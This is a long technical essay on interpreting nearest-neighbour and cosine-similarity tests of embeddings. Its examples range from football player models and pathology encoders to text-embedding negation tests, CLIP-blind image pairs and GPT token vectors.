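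In *RisingBALLER*, Adjileye (2024) trained a small transformer on 1,792 matches from five big European leagues in the 2015–16 season. The model represents each player in a match as the sum of four vectors, which stand for his ID, position, team and statistics in that match. Training hides a quarter of the players, and the model learns to identify them. Adjileye used cosine similarity to find the ten nearest neighbours of several well-known players, then retrained the model without the team vector and repeated the search.

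| Query | Team-mates among the ten neighbours, with the team vector | Without the team vector |
|---|---|---|
| Cristiano Ronaldo | 9 | 6 |
| Lionel Messi | 10 | 5 |
| Mesut Özil | 10 | 4 |
| Kyle Walker | 9 | 1 |

Özil was a playmaker, yet his neighbours in the original model included Arsenal's goalkeeper, Petr Čech. Without the team vector, Walker's list consisted mostly of right backs at other English clubs. Removing the vector also lowered the best accuracy at naming hidden players from 79% to 58%, which suggests that the model had relied heavily on the team.

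Goalkeepers behaved differently. Even with the team vector, all ten neighbours of Manuel Neuer were goalkeepers, and nine of them played for other clubs. Someone who checked only goalkeepers would conclude that the embedding encodes role and miss the effect of the team.

Removing the team vector didn't remove all information about the team, because a hidden player's team-mates are still visible in the same match. Information about the league also remained. All 40 neighbours in the last column's lists played in the same league as the query, probably because the data contains only league matches, so players never appear alongside anyone from another league. Adjileye mentions a bias towards the league only for goalkeepers. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, since the vectors had 64 coordinates with the team input and 128 without it.

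### Designs that separate the factors

Hiding a factor during training, as Adjileye did, stops the model from copying a label but not from inferring it, so it is useful to count how many neighbours still share the factor. Hiding a factor also requires retraining, which is rarely possible with someone else's model.

Restricting the candidate pool requires no retraining, so it works with any finished model. If every candidate is a left back, a vector that encodes only role cannot rank them better than chance, so a good score must come from something else, such as playing style or club. Excluding the query's team-mates similarly rules out team as the source of a good score. Either restriction shrinks the pool, so the chance level needs recalculating.

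A test of identity can require the correct match to come from a different context than the query. *6MapNet* (2021) describes an early version in football, which identified anonymised players from a few games of tracking data. How much such a test shows depends on what changes between the two contexts. A new game changes the opponents, and a new season may change some of the team-mates, but most players keep their club and position, so the test can separate identity from club only for players who change clubs.

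Comparing hit rates factor by factor also shows which factor matters more when they conflict. Research on microscope images of tissue has developed this design furthest, because hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently and a model can pick up those differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) takes the 50 nearest neighbours of every image, counts how many share its biological class, and divides by how many come from the same medical centre. Neighbours that share both are included in both counts, which pulls the ratio towards 1. If 45 of 50 neighbours share both, four share only the biological class and one shares only the centre, the ratio is 49/46, or 1.07, even though four of the five neighbours that share just one factor share the biological class.

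In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) searched outwards from each image until they had found the five nearest images of the same tissue type from other centres and the five nearest of the other type from the same centre. They then compared the average distances to the two groups. A fixed-length list of neighbours would often have contained neither kind. In their main dataset of 20,400 images, the first neighbour of either kind typically appeared at about rank 149, because the closer ones shared both tissue type and centre.

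All 20 pathology models tested encoded both tissue type and medical centre. A majority vote among an image's nearest neighbours identified tumour or normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy and the medical centre with 91% to 100%, with each class weighted equally. The models differed much more in the comparison of distances. CONCH and Hibou-L both scored 97% for tissue type, but 22.5% of images in CONCH and 99.3% in Hibou-L were at least as close to different tissue from their own centre as to the same tissue from another centre. The vote still identified tissue accurately in Hibou-L because an image's closest neighbours usually shared both its tissue type and its centre.

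The same comparison would work for footballers, using left backs at other clubs and team-mates in other roles. The two groups should be the same size. If there are 100 left backs at other clubs and only 25 team-mates in other roles, the nearest five of the 100 will tend to be closer than the nearest five of the 25, even if neither factor affects the vectors. Repeatedly drawing 25 of the left backs at random removes this advantage.

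### How an embedding can pass for role and fail for identity

Suppose that someone has separate vectors for six players in 2021 and 2022, three of them left backs and three strikers. Each player's 2022 vector serves as a query, and the pool contains all six vectors from 2021. The invented cosines are:

| Query, 2022 | Same player, 2021 | The two others in the same role, 2021 | Closest player in the other role, 2021 |
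|---|---|---|---|
| Left back A | 0.91 | 0.94, 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Left back B | 0.93 | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Left back C | 0.88 | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Striker D | 0.90 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Striker E | 0.94 | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Striker F | 0.89 | 0.91, 0.87 | 0.29 |

The nearest neighbour has the right role for all six queries, against a chance level of 50%. It is the right player only for B and E, a hit rate of 33%.

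That 33% is no evidence that the vectors encode identity, because an embedding that encoded only role would do as well. It would narrow the pool to three candidates and find the right player one time in three. A random choice from the whole pool would be right one time in six, but role alone could account for the improvement. A test of identity therefore needs a chance level calculated within each role, or within each combination of role and club if club could also explain the matches.

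### What role masking changes in ScoutGPT

ScoutGPT, the model of K League matches that Hong and colleagues published in March 2026, is a good test case because it represents player, role and team separately. Each phase of play begins with a block of 54 tokens. Each side has one token for the team and two for each of its eleven players, the first for role and the second for identity. There are 16 possible roles, from goalkeeper to right forward. The block's last eight tokens give the period, minute, goals and cards. Each event then takes ten tokens, which record the team, role and ID of the player who acts, the type of action, where it starts and ends, the time since the previous event and whether the action succeeded.

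If the role tokens were visible, the model could predict that a left back will pass from the left side of defence without learning anything about that player. Role masking hides these tokens during event prediction, so the model has to rely on the player's ID and the events so far.

Hong and colleagues stopped having their model predict player IDs because doing so made the vectors reflect team more than playing style. A plausible explanation is that knowing which two clubs are playing rules out nearly all of the 1,490 players in the data, so vectors that encode club make the prediction much easier. The researchers give no figures for the effect, but Adjileye's model also learned to name players, and its lists were full of team-mates. An earlier version of the ScoutGPT paper gives a more practical reason for dropping the prediction. The model never has to choose an ID when it generates a match,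 because it predicts a team and a role, and the program then looks up the corresponding player in the line-up.

The player vectors still clustered by role when the role tokens were hidden. Hong and colleagues plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Players in the same role formed visible groups, and versatile players appeared between groups. For example, Jinsub Park, who played 4,383 minutes at centre back and 3,930 in two midfield roles, was between the centre backs and the defensive midfielders.

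The clusters persist because role affects almost everything the model has to predict. A left back's actions mostly start on the left and often in his own half, and he crosses more than a centre back does. Hiding the role token leaves the player's vector as one of the few places where the model can store this information, so masking may make the player vectors encode more about role.

ScoutGPT still predicts the role of the player who acts next, and gets it right 63% of the time. The role label is missing only from the input, so training continues to adjust the player vectors to help predict it. The paper nonetheless describes the vectors as learned without positional supervision.

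### Finding the same player in another season

Hong and colleagues tested whether the vectors identify individual players by searching across the 2021, 2022 and 2023 seasons. Each query was a player's vector from one season, and the pool contained only vectors from the other seasons. They included only players who appeared in at least two seasons, and counted a hit when the same player was among the k nearest neighbours. For comparison, they ran the same search on vectors made from ordinary match statistics.

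| Vectors | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoutGPT with role masking | 9.20% | 21.97% | 30.90% |
| ScoutGPT without role masking | 8.48% | 20.02% | 27.05% |
| Plain statistics | 8.98% | 21.36% | 30.34% |

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of queries, the size of the pool, the similarity measure or the method for making season vectors. The method matters because ScoutGPT's table has only one row per player, which is the same in every season. Hong and colleagues could have given each player a new ID every season, or averaged his contextual vectors over a season. These averages would also contain information about his team-mates and opponents. If they trained a separate model for each season, the models' axes wouldn't normally correspond.

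We can still put rough limits on chance. The training seasons contain 1,090 players, so there are at most 3,270 queries and at most 2,180 vectors in each query's pool. If two vectors in a pool that large are correct, a random choice would be right 0.09% of the time. Even in a much smaller pool, 9.20% would be far above chance.

Role alone could explain part of the result, though. If the 2,180 vectors were spread evenly over 16 roles, about 136 would have the same role as the query. An embedding that recorded only role would then find the player 1.5% of the time at top 1 and 14% at top 10. By this estimate, role could account for nearly half the hit rate at top 10 but much less at top 1.

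Club is a more serious alternative explanation, because the test requires a different season but not a different team. The K League's two divisions have about two dozen clubs, so each would have about six of those 136 vectors. For a player who stayed at his club, two of the six would be his own, and an embedding that recorded only role and club would retrieve him about one time in three. ScoutGPT's 9.20% is well below that, so its vectors evidently don't encode role and club that precisely. But the club may still have helped with many of the hits. Hong and colleagues already identify players who changed clubs in order to simulate transfers, and a separate hit rate for those players would be much better evidence that the embeddings encode identity.

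The lead over plain statistics at top 1 is only 0.22 points, or about seven queries out of 3,270. The standard error of a hit rate p over n queries is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.092 × 0.908 / 3,270) = 0.005

or about 0.5 points. This is a minimum, because there were probably fewer queries, and several queries from one player are not independent. The lead is less than half the uncertainty in either score, so the published figures don't show that ScoutGPT identifies players better than ordinary statistics do.

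A paired test could reach a different conclusion, because it would compare the two methods query by query, presumably on the same queries. Only queries on which exactly one method succeeds affect the result. If ScoutGPT found eight players that the statistics missed, and the statistics found one that ScoutGPT missed, the p-value would be 0.04. If those counts were 150 and 143, the lead would still be seven but the p-value would be about 0.7. Such different kinds of vector probably disagree on many queries, so I expect the paired test would find no clear difference either. Running it requires the result for each query, which the totals don't provide.

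Role masking has a clearer effect. At top 10 it raises the hit rate by 3.85 points. Even without pairing, that is about 3.4 standard errors with 3,270 queries and 2.4 with half as many. At top 1 the gain is 0.72 points, only about one standard error. Hong and colleagues attribute the gain to vectors that capture more of each player's own behaviour. Masking may instead have pushed more role information into the vectors, which would also help to find a player who kept his position. Repeating the search within each role would help distinguish these explanations.

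### Player vectors without role labels

*EventGPT* (Lee, So and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model from much of the same team, trained on five seasons of Premier League matches. Its opening block lists the 22 players by ID and gives the minute, score and cards. The model then predicts the type, place, time, success and estimated value of each action. It takes the acting player's ID as an input but never predicts it. The model has no role tokens or other role labels in its input or output, yet its player vectors cluster by role in a t-SNE plot. This is better evidence than ScoutGPT's clusters that patterns of play alone can reveal a role.

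Lee and colleagues also used cosine similarity to search for replacements for Bukayo Saka, Arsenal's right winger. Their table shows Mohamed Salah at rank 4, Noni Madueke at 5, Bryan Mbeumo at 7 and Riyad Mahrez at 16. Encouragingly, none of the four played for Arsenal in the seasons covered. But the table omits the other twelve players in the top sixteen, who could include Saka's team-mates. The full list would show whether EventGPT has the same problem as Adjileye's model.

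They then replaced Saka's ID with each candidate's and calculated the value the model predicted for that player in Saka's matches. The model predicted 18.59 for Saka himself, 19.78 for Salah, 19.36 for Madueke, 17.50 for Mahrez and 11.80 for Mbeumo. Mbeumo was closer to Saka by cosine similarity than Mahrez was, but his predicted value was much lower. Cosine similarity therefore doesn't measure how similar the model's predictions for two players are in this situation.

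In their June 2026 TabTransformer study, Yang and colleagues trained a model without player or team IDs and averaged each player's action vectors over the 2015–16 season. They retrieved the five nearest neighbours of each of six famous players, and all 30 neighbours had the same position as the query player. This would be strong evidence that the embeddings encode role, but the six queries were chosen by hand. It provides almost no evidence about identity or style, because the cosines all lie between 0.998 and 1.000. All five neighbours of Robert Lewandowski have a printed cosine of 1.000, as do all five of Sergio Ramos.

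Yang and colleagues attribute the high values to averaging, which removes much of the variation between players in the same position. What those players share dominates the cosine, so any remaining differences hardly affect it. Subtracting the average vector for the position would make those differences visible.

The way the vectors are built may also contribute. Each has 911 coordinates. Of these, 896 come from the learned embeddings of 28 categorical features, with 32 coordinates per feature. The other 15 are numerical features, such as pitch coordinates, which the paper describes as raw. If they were left on their original scale, a coordinate that runs to 120 metres or yards could outweigh hundreds of smaller learned values, and the cosine would mostly compare where players act on the pitch. Repeating the search with only those 15 numbers would show how much the learned part adds.

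The same data would also allow a test of identity. One could average each player's vectors separately over odd and even matches, then use one average to search for the other among players in the same position. If the cosines can't distinguish a centre back from others in his position even at full numerical precision, scouts have little reason to trust the order of the list.

### Names in an image generator

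The nearest neighbour of a person's name can also have several explanations. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop an image generator from depicting one person without affecting its images of similar people. To find which people the model represents as similar, they used the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns a written prompt into vectors that guide the image. They averaged the vectors of each person's name tokens at layer 9 over many prompts, then compared the averages for 100 well-known people by cosine similarity.

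Barack Obama's nearest neighbour was Michelle Obama, with a cosine of 0.574. Joe Biden came second at 0.394, followed by Kerry Washington at 0.338 and David Cameron at 0.332. The presence of Biden and Cameron suggests that the embedding encodes political role, since both led governments. Michelle Obama did not, but she shares Barack Obama's family and surname, and people often write about the two on the same occasions. Kerry Washington is an actress who shares her surname with a president and the capital, so her place on the list is hard to interpret.

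Averaging the name tokens makes the shared surname a particularly likely explanation. If each name has two token vectors of equal length, the vector for "Obama" is the same in both names, and the vectors are otherwise unrelated, the averages have a cosine of 0.5 from the surname alone. In the actual encoder, the surname's vector can change with the first name before it, so its contribution may be smaller. But a cosine of this size doesn't require a shared name. Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman scored 0.506, and Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi scored 0.460.

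Further comparisons could separate the explanations. Comparing unrelated people who share a surname would show the effect of the name, and comparing married couples with different surnames would show the effect of family. A test could also describe people without naming them, much as Shivam and colleagues did when they measured how strongly prompts activated a direction associated with Elon Musk. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that his name did, while Bill Gates produced little. Some information about Musk therefore doesn't depend on his name, although this test used a learned direction rather than cosine neighbours.

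### Which words carry the subject's identity

A contextual vector can also encode the identity of the items around it. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested this with trained probes on the 2018 language models BERT, GPT and ELMo. They used five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". A probe had to use the vector of a single word, such as *questioned*, to predict a property of another word, such as whether the subject was singular, masculine or animate.

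The sentences all had the same structure, so the probe could not succeed by using a word's grammatical position. Klafka and Ettinger also ran each test on static GloVe vectors, which cannot reflect the rest of the sentence. These scored at chance for every word except the one whose property was in question, so any success on the other words had to come from context. GPT processes text from left to right, so its vectors for words before the subject cannot encode information about the subject, and these also scored at chance.

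GPT's vectors revealed the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly on every later word. BERT's vectors also carried number and animacy across the sentence, but on words other than the subject they revealed the subject's gender only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Inserting a phrase such as "who was hungry" after the subject hardly changed the pattern, so the information was not confined to adjacent words.

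To test identity, Klafka and Ettinger had the probe choose the subject from 30 nouns. Its accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%. The probe could still identify the subject from BERT and GPT embeddings at the end of the sentence, but with ELMo its accuracy dropped sharply after the verb. They concluded that the models encode general features such as number more strongly than the identity of a particular word.

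That conclusion is plausible, but the two kinds of test are not equally hard. Guessing is right half the time with two options and 3.3% of the time with 30, so a lower score on the identity test doesn't by itself mean the vectors contain less information about identity. A probe for animacy could also succeed by recognising individual nouns, if the same ones appeared in its training and test sentences. Testing it on nouns absent from its training sentences would show whether it had learned animacy as a general feature.

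Osman and colleagues' more recent results for Qwen3-8B concern a token's own identity. A neighbour check could test for the identity of surrounding words by using many sentences with the same verb and varying subjects, and counting how often the verb's nearest vectors come from sentences with the same subject. Every candidate would be the same word in the same role, so neither the word nor its role could explain a match. The objects would need to vary independently of the subjects, or a shared object could produce the match instead.

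## Looking for differences the embedding ignores

Besides examining what neighbours have in common, a researcher can pick a difference that matters, such as whether a sentence contains "not", and test whether items that differ only in that respect are still close together.

A high cosine between sentences with different meanings is notable only if sentences with the same meaning don't score higher. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, negated the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". In BGE-base, a widely used text embedding model, the headline had a cosine of 0.96 with its negation but only 0.88 with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". A search for the headline would therefore rank the negation above the paraphrase.

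### Building the pairs

The test needs three versions of each item:

1. Start with an original and write a near-copy that changes only the property of interest. Researchers call this near-copy a foil.
2. Find a partner that means the same as the original, such as a paraphrase or a translation.
3. Confirm, preferably with human readers, that the foil differs in meaning and the partner does not.
4. Compare the original's cosine with each of them, and report how often the foil scores higher. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

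In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) generated foils automatically. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and generates a new sentence from it. Swapping two nodes turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". The original's partner might be the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". They kept only foils that a separate model classed as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people read 200 of the pairs, and each found a change of meaning in at least 98% of them.

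The choice of partners can matter as much as the choice of foils. Li and colleagues took paraphrases from two collections, one with an average word similarity to the originals of 0.9 and the other 0.4. LaBSE, a model trained to match translations, had the best score of 29 models on the first collection (0.97, combining accuracy and AUC) but came 20th on the second, with 0.54. Foils nearly always repeat the original's words, so a partner that is worded differently is at a disadvantage.

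This imbalance is hard to avoid when people write the examples. Frias (2026) explains in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while rephrasing it replaces most of the words. In his examples, a reversal and its original shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 6% for a full rewrite and its original. He therefore gave each original four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite decision and similar or different wording.

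When Frias compared closely worded reversals with freely worded paraphrases, the AUC was 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal in those tests scored above every paraphrase. When both had the same overlap with the original, his two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90, while the encoder from a working product stayed near chance. Each group held only ten pairs, and the interval around the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

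Tests with unequal word overlap are realistic, since paraphrases often use different words, and they show which item a search would return first. Tests with equal overlap show whether the embedding registers the change of meaning at all. Reporting only one of these results can easily mislead readers about the other.

### Negation and swapped roles

Cao tested eight embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Among pairs rated 0.8 or higher, a negated copy of the first sentence outranked the paraphrase 23% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 16% for mxbai-embed-large to 27% for E5-base. Among looser paraphrases, rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negated copy ranked higher about half the time.

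Text embeddings may handle swapped roles even worse than negation, their best-known weakness. Li and colleagues conclude that models capture negation poorly, reporting that negation accounts for 29% of cases in which a foil outranked a paraphrase and role swaps for 21%. But their percentages for the five kinds of foil add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all errors rather than error rates. If so, a role swap was about 1.7 times as likely as a negation to outrank the paraphrase, because negated sentences made up about 37% of the foils and role swaps only 16%.

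A later test from the same group points in the same direction. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) used translations as the partners. Given a sentence in another language, the test asks whether the original English sentence or its foil has the higher cosine with it. The translation usually shares few words with either, so overlap hardly favours the foil. These are the error rates for six of the 17 models, averaged over 200 languages:

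| Model | Negation | Swapped roles | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 5.5% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| LaBSE | 10.4% | 9.7% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 12.0% | 17.9% | 16.4% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 12.9% | 23.5% | 20.2% |
| Jina v5 text-small | 20.3% | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 28.5% | 31.8% | 31.8% |

Across all 17 models, the average error rate was 16% for negation and 21% for swapped roles. Larger Qwen3 models did better than smaller ones, but the 8-billion-parameter model still did worse than LaBSE, which has under 600 million parameters.

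Two features of the design bias these rates in opposite directions. Many of the 200 languages are rare in training data, so some errors occur because the model represents the language poorly, rather than because of insensitivity to negation or roles. Only the foil has been converted to a graph and back to text, which can lose detail. The median foil is 20 tokens long and the median original 24, so a model may reject some foils because they omit information. Regenerating the original from its unedited graph would remove that advantage.

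Longer texts make a small change harder to detect. On another of their datasets, Michail and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 16% from single sentences to paragraphs in which each foil altered only one sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR embedding of a long sentence about Fulbright grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while a negation gave 0.98.

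Frias audited a safeguard that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.83. Raising the threshold would have helped little, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

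### Changed numbers

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gives an investor's stake as 20% and the wrong one as 5%. Across 13 embedding models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the right answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question 54% of the time.

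Accuracy depended on how the numbers were written. With four-digit integers, the average was exactly at chance. With numbers such as 0.8, NV-Embed-v2 was right 74% of the time, the best result in the study. Models built on large language models averaged 56% and older encoders 51%. Most models improved when Deng and colleagues removed the financial context and asked only which number was above 200, so the surrounding words seem to make the embedding less sensitive to the number.

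An embedding could place 5% and 20% far apart and still fail this test, because it must also place "over 15%" closer to 20% than to 5%. A model can also score near 50% overall while following a consistent pattern. If it always gave the larger number the higher cosine, it would be right on every "above" question and wrong on every "below" question. Deng and colleagues found markedly higher accuracy on "above" questions.

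A better test of only whether the embedding distinguishes numbers is to compare a paraphrase that keeps the number with a copy that changes it. Frias's audit included some edits of this kind. In the product's encoder, changed quantities had an AUC of 0.16 on one set of instructions and 0.07 on another, so the altered instruction usually scored above the faithful rewrites. Negation came much closer to chance, at 0.43 and 0.44. He had not matched these pairs for overlap, so the figures mostly show how strongly wording outweighs a changed quantity.

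### What contrastive training rewards

Most current text embedding models learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Tehenan (2025), in *Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings*, gives the usual loss for a batch of N texts:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(xᵢ, xᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(xᵢ, xⱼ)/τ) ]

Here xᵢ is a text, xᵢ⁺ is its partner, and sim is usually the cosine. In the common version, the sum in the denominator covers the partner and a set of negatives, which are texts that should end up further away. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives.

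Suppose that τ is 0.05, the partner has a cosine of 0.90 with the text, and 1,000 negatives on other topics have cosines of 0.20. Relative to the partner, each negative contributes exp((0.20 − 0.90)/0.05), or about 0.0000008. The loss is log(1 + 0.0008), or 0.0008, so training has almost nothing left to improve. One negated copy of the text with a cosine of 0.95 would contribute exp(1), or 2.7, and raise the loss to 1.31. If the batch contains no such copy, no term in the loss lowers its cosine with the text.

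Randomly chosen negatives are rarely near-copies of the sentence they are compared with. A model can tell "the dog bit the man" from a sentence about bond yields by the words *dog* and *bit* alone, so it doesn't need to encode who bit whom. Training on positive pairs can even remove a distinction. If the data pairs "Is coffee bad for you?" with passages that say it is not, training pulls sentences with and without a negation together.

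LaBSE's training included hard negatives, which are wrong candidates chosen because they resemble the right one. That may help explain its high rank in the translation test.

The obvious remedy is to add foils to the training negatives. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of four encoders, one on ordinary search questions alone and one with added foils that swapped roles, negated a statement or reversed a spatial relation. The foils considerably lowered the cosines for negation and spatial changes. Role swaps and similar reorderings improved less clearly, and their scores still overlapped with those of other pairs.

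The change that brought this improvement also made ordinary search worse. On retrieval tests that neither version had trained on, the ranking score fell by 8% to 9% in three small encoders and by 40% in a larger one, GTE-ModernBERT. Both versions trained for the same length of time, so the second may have seen fewer ordinary examples, which could explain part of the drop.

Ralev and colleagues expected a conflict for geometric reasons. A search engine needs a text's vector to be close to the vectors for the things the text mentions. The unit vector with the highest total cosine to a set of unit vectors is their sum, rescaled to length one. A sum doesn't depend on order, so a text vector built this way would be the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Real encoders can depart from the sum, but the further they do, the less closely the vector matches the topic. The argument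 explains why the vectors for such pairs tend to be close, but it doesn't imply a loss as large as 40%.

They therefore recommend using cosine to find candidates and a second model to check them. A small transformer that compared the two texts token by token rejected foils much more reliably than single-vector cosine did. Adding up each token's best match did not work, because a foil contains nearly all the same tokens.

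### Image pairs that CLIP places together

CLIP learns by contrast too, matching each image to its own caption among many others. Captions often omit details such as which way an animal faces, and a model can usually pick the right caption without them. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for differences that CLIP misses as a result, without deciding in advance which ones to test. They embedded large collections of photographs with both CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

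From what distinguished the images in these pairs, they identified nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- the presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other objects
- colour and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
- text in the image
- viewpoint and perspective

They turned 150 pairs of images into 300 questions, such as which way a dog is facing, and gave credit only if a model answered correctly for both images in a pair. Guessing would earn 25%. People scored 95.7%, Google's Gemini 40.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4V 38.7%. These models date from around the start of 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the scores don't show what current multimodal models can do.

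Many multimodal models of the time used CLIP to turn an image into vectors for a language model, and the study found that the patterns that were hard for CLIP tended to be hard for these models too. Adding DINOv2's features to CLIP's improved their answers. Both results suggest that the image encoder was part of the problem. But nine patterns are few for a correlation, and a second encoder adds all kinds of information, not only what CLIP misses.

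Mining pairs with a second model can turn up differences that nobody thought to write foils for, but it misses those that have little effect on both models' embeddings. Because the search selects extreme cases, the number of pairs found is weak evidence of how often CLIP would confuse two ordinary photographs.

More recently, *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, and a newer model, WAVE-7B. In both, a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase with the same meaning. In WAVE-7B, descriptions that differed only in which sound they negated still had a similarity of 0.90. The vectors recorded which sounds a description mentioned much better than which one it excluded, and the same weakness appeared when the models ranked audio clips.

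### Recovering the difference from the same vectors

A close pair shows only that a difference has little weight in the cosine. The vectors may still encode it, as with the players' footedness earlier. Suppose sentence vectors have three coordinates, for topic, wording and negation. The original is (2, 1, 0.3), a paraphrase is (2, 0, 0.3) and a negated copy is (2, 1, −0.3). The original has a cosine of 0.90 with the paraphrase and 0.96 with the negated copy, much like the polar bear headlines. The vectors already encode the negation, so multiplying the third coordinate of all three by 4 gives it more weight, and the cosines become 0.92 and 0.55.

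Cao did the same with real embeddings, leaving the models unchanged. For a text T, its paraphrase P and its negated version N, the difference between the two cosines is a sum over coordinates:

cos(T, P) − cos(T, N) = Σₖ vₖ

A coordinate with a large positive vₖ helps rank the paraphrase first. Cao averaged each vₖ over a set of training examples, gave more weight to coordinates with higher averages, and recalculated the cosines on other examples.

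He tried this on a benchmark where the model must pick the right paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms, so guessing gives 33%. Weights learned from only 200 examples raised the average accuracy of the eight models from 59% to 74%. Accuracy for a larger model, gte-Qwen2-7B, rose from 82% to 87%. Rescaling coordinates cannot add information about a text, so the original vectors must already have contained the information the new ranking used.

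The weights were fairly specific to the kind of negation, though. When Cao learned them from simple negations and applied them to this benchmark, the eight models gained only 2.4 points. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from regularities in how the benchmark's candidates are written. Learning weights after randomly swapping the paraphrase and negated labels would be a useful control, and testing on sentences by different writers would show how far the weights generalise.

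Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) offer weaker evidence from 25 models in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*. They embedded 90 pairs of contradictory statements. The number of neighbours the two sides shared correlated only weakly with a model's benchmark score (−0.23 to 0.39 in English, French and Italian). How strongly their differences were concentrated in a few directions correlated better with the score (0.41 to 0.71). This is consistent with the idea that contradiction can occupy a small part of the vector that neighbour lists barely reflect, but the study doesn't recover the contradiction from any single pair.

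Some methods change the vectors before separating such differences. Opitz and colleagues describe one, S3BERT, which retrains an encoder so that different parts of its vector reflect negation, roles and quantities. It can show that "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" match in their concepts and differ in number. Because S3BERT retrains the encoder, its success doesn't show that the original vectors held the same information.

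A test of a particular embedding must keep the vectors fixed while training a probe or a set of weights on some pairs, then test it on new ones. A failed probe would not prove that the difference is absent, but it is clearly absent when two inputs have exactly the same vector. For example, averaging static word vectors gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same vector, so no later calculation on the average can recover who was bitten.

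## Applying the check inside a language model

A neighbour check inside a language model can suggest how the model will behave, which anyone who can prompt the model can then test. Researchers have applied the check to the vectors for the model's vocabulary, which led them to words that GPT-3 couldn't repeat, and to directions that a second network extracts from the model's internal activity.

### The input and output tables

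The static vectors from which a language model starts form its input table, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To predict the next token, a model compares the last contextual vector, h, with every row of an output table. If e_i is the output row of token i, the token's score is e_i · h and its probability is

p_i = exp(e_i · h) / Σⱼ exp(e_j · h)

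GPT-2 uses one embedding table for both input and output (tied embeddings). GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has the same vocabulary but separate input and output tables.

Cosines between rows of the output table are partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector c to every row changes every score by the same amount, c · h, where h is the final hidden state. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the cosines. Subtracting the average row from every row removes this ambiguity, so any search of an output table is worth repeating after that subtraction.

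### Tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, tested whether related tokens have similar vectors. They grouped the token vectors with k-means, which places a number of centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Many of the clusters contained related tokens. But when they looked up the token closest to each centre, they kept finding the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens rarely belonged to the clusters whose centres they were closest to.

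A token outside a cluster can be the closest one to its centre because, in hundreds of dimensions, each member can differ from that centre in its own direction. Suppose every member is 1.0 from the cluster's centre, and that centre is 0.4 from the centre of the whole vocabulary. A token only 0.06 from the vocabulary's centre is then at most 0.46 from the cluster's centre, closer than any member.

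Many of the odd tokens were among the closest to the average of all the token vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, one reader suggested that the tokens were simply hubs. That explains why central tokens turn up repeatedly, but not why these particular tokens are central.

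The researchers then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the tokens, using twelve similar requests. It answered " guiIcon" with "idiosyncrasy" and "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and sometimes replied that it couldn't hear. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

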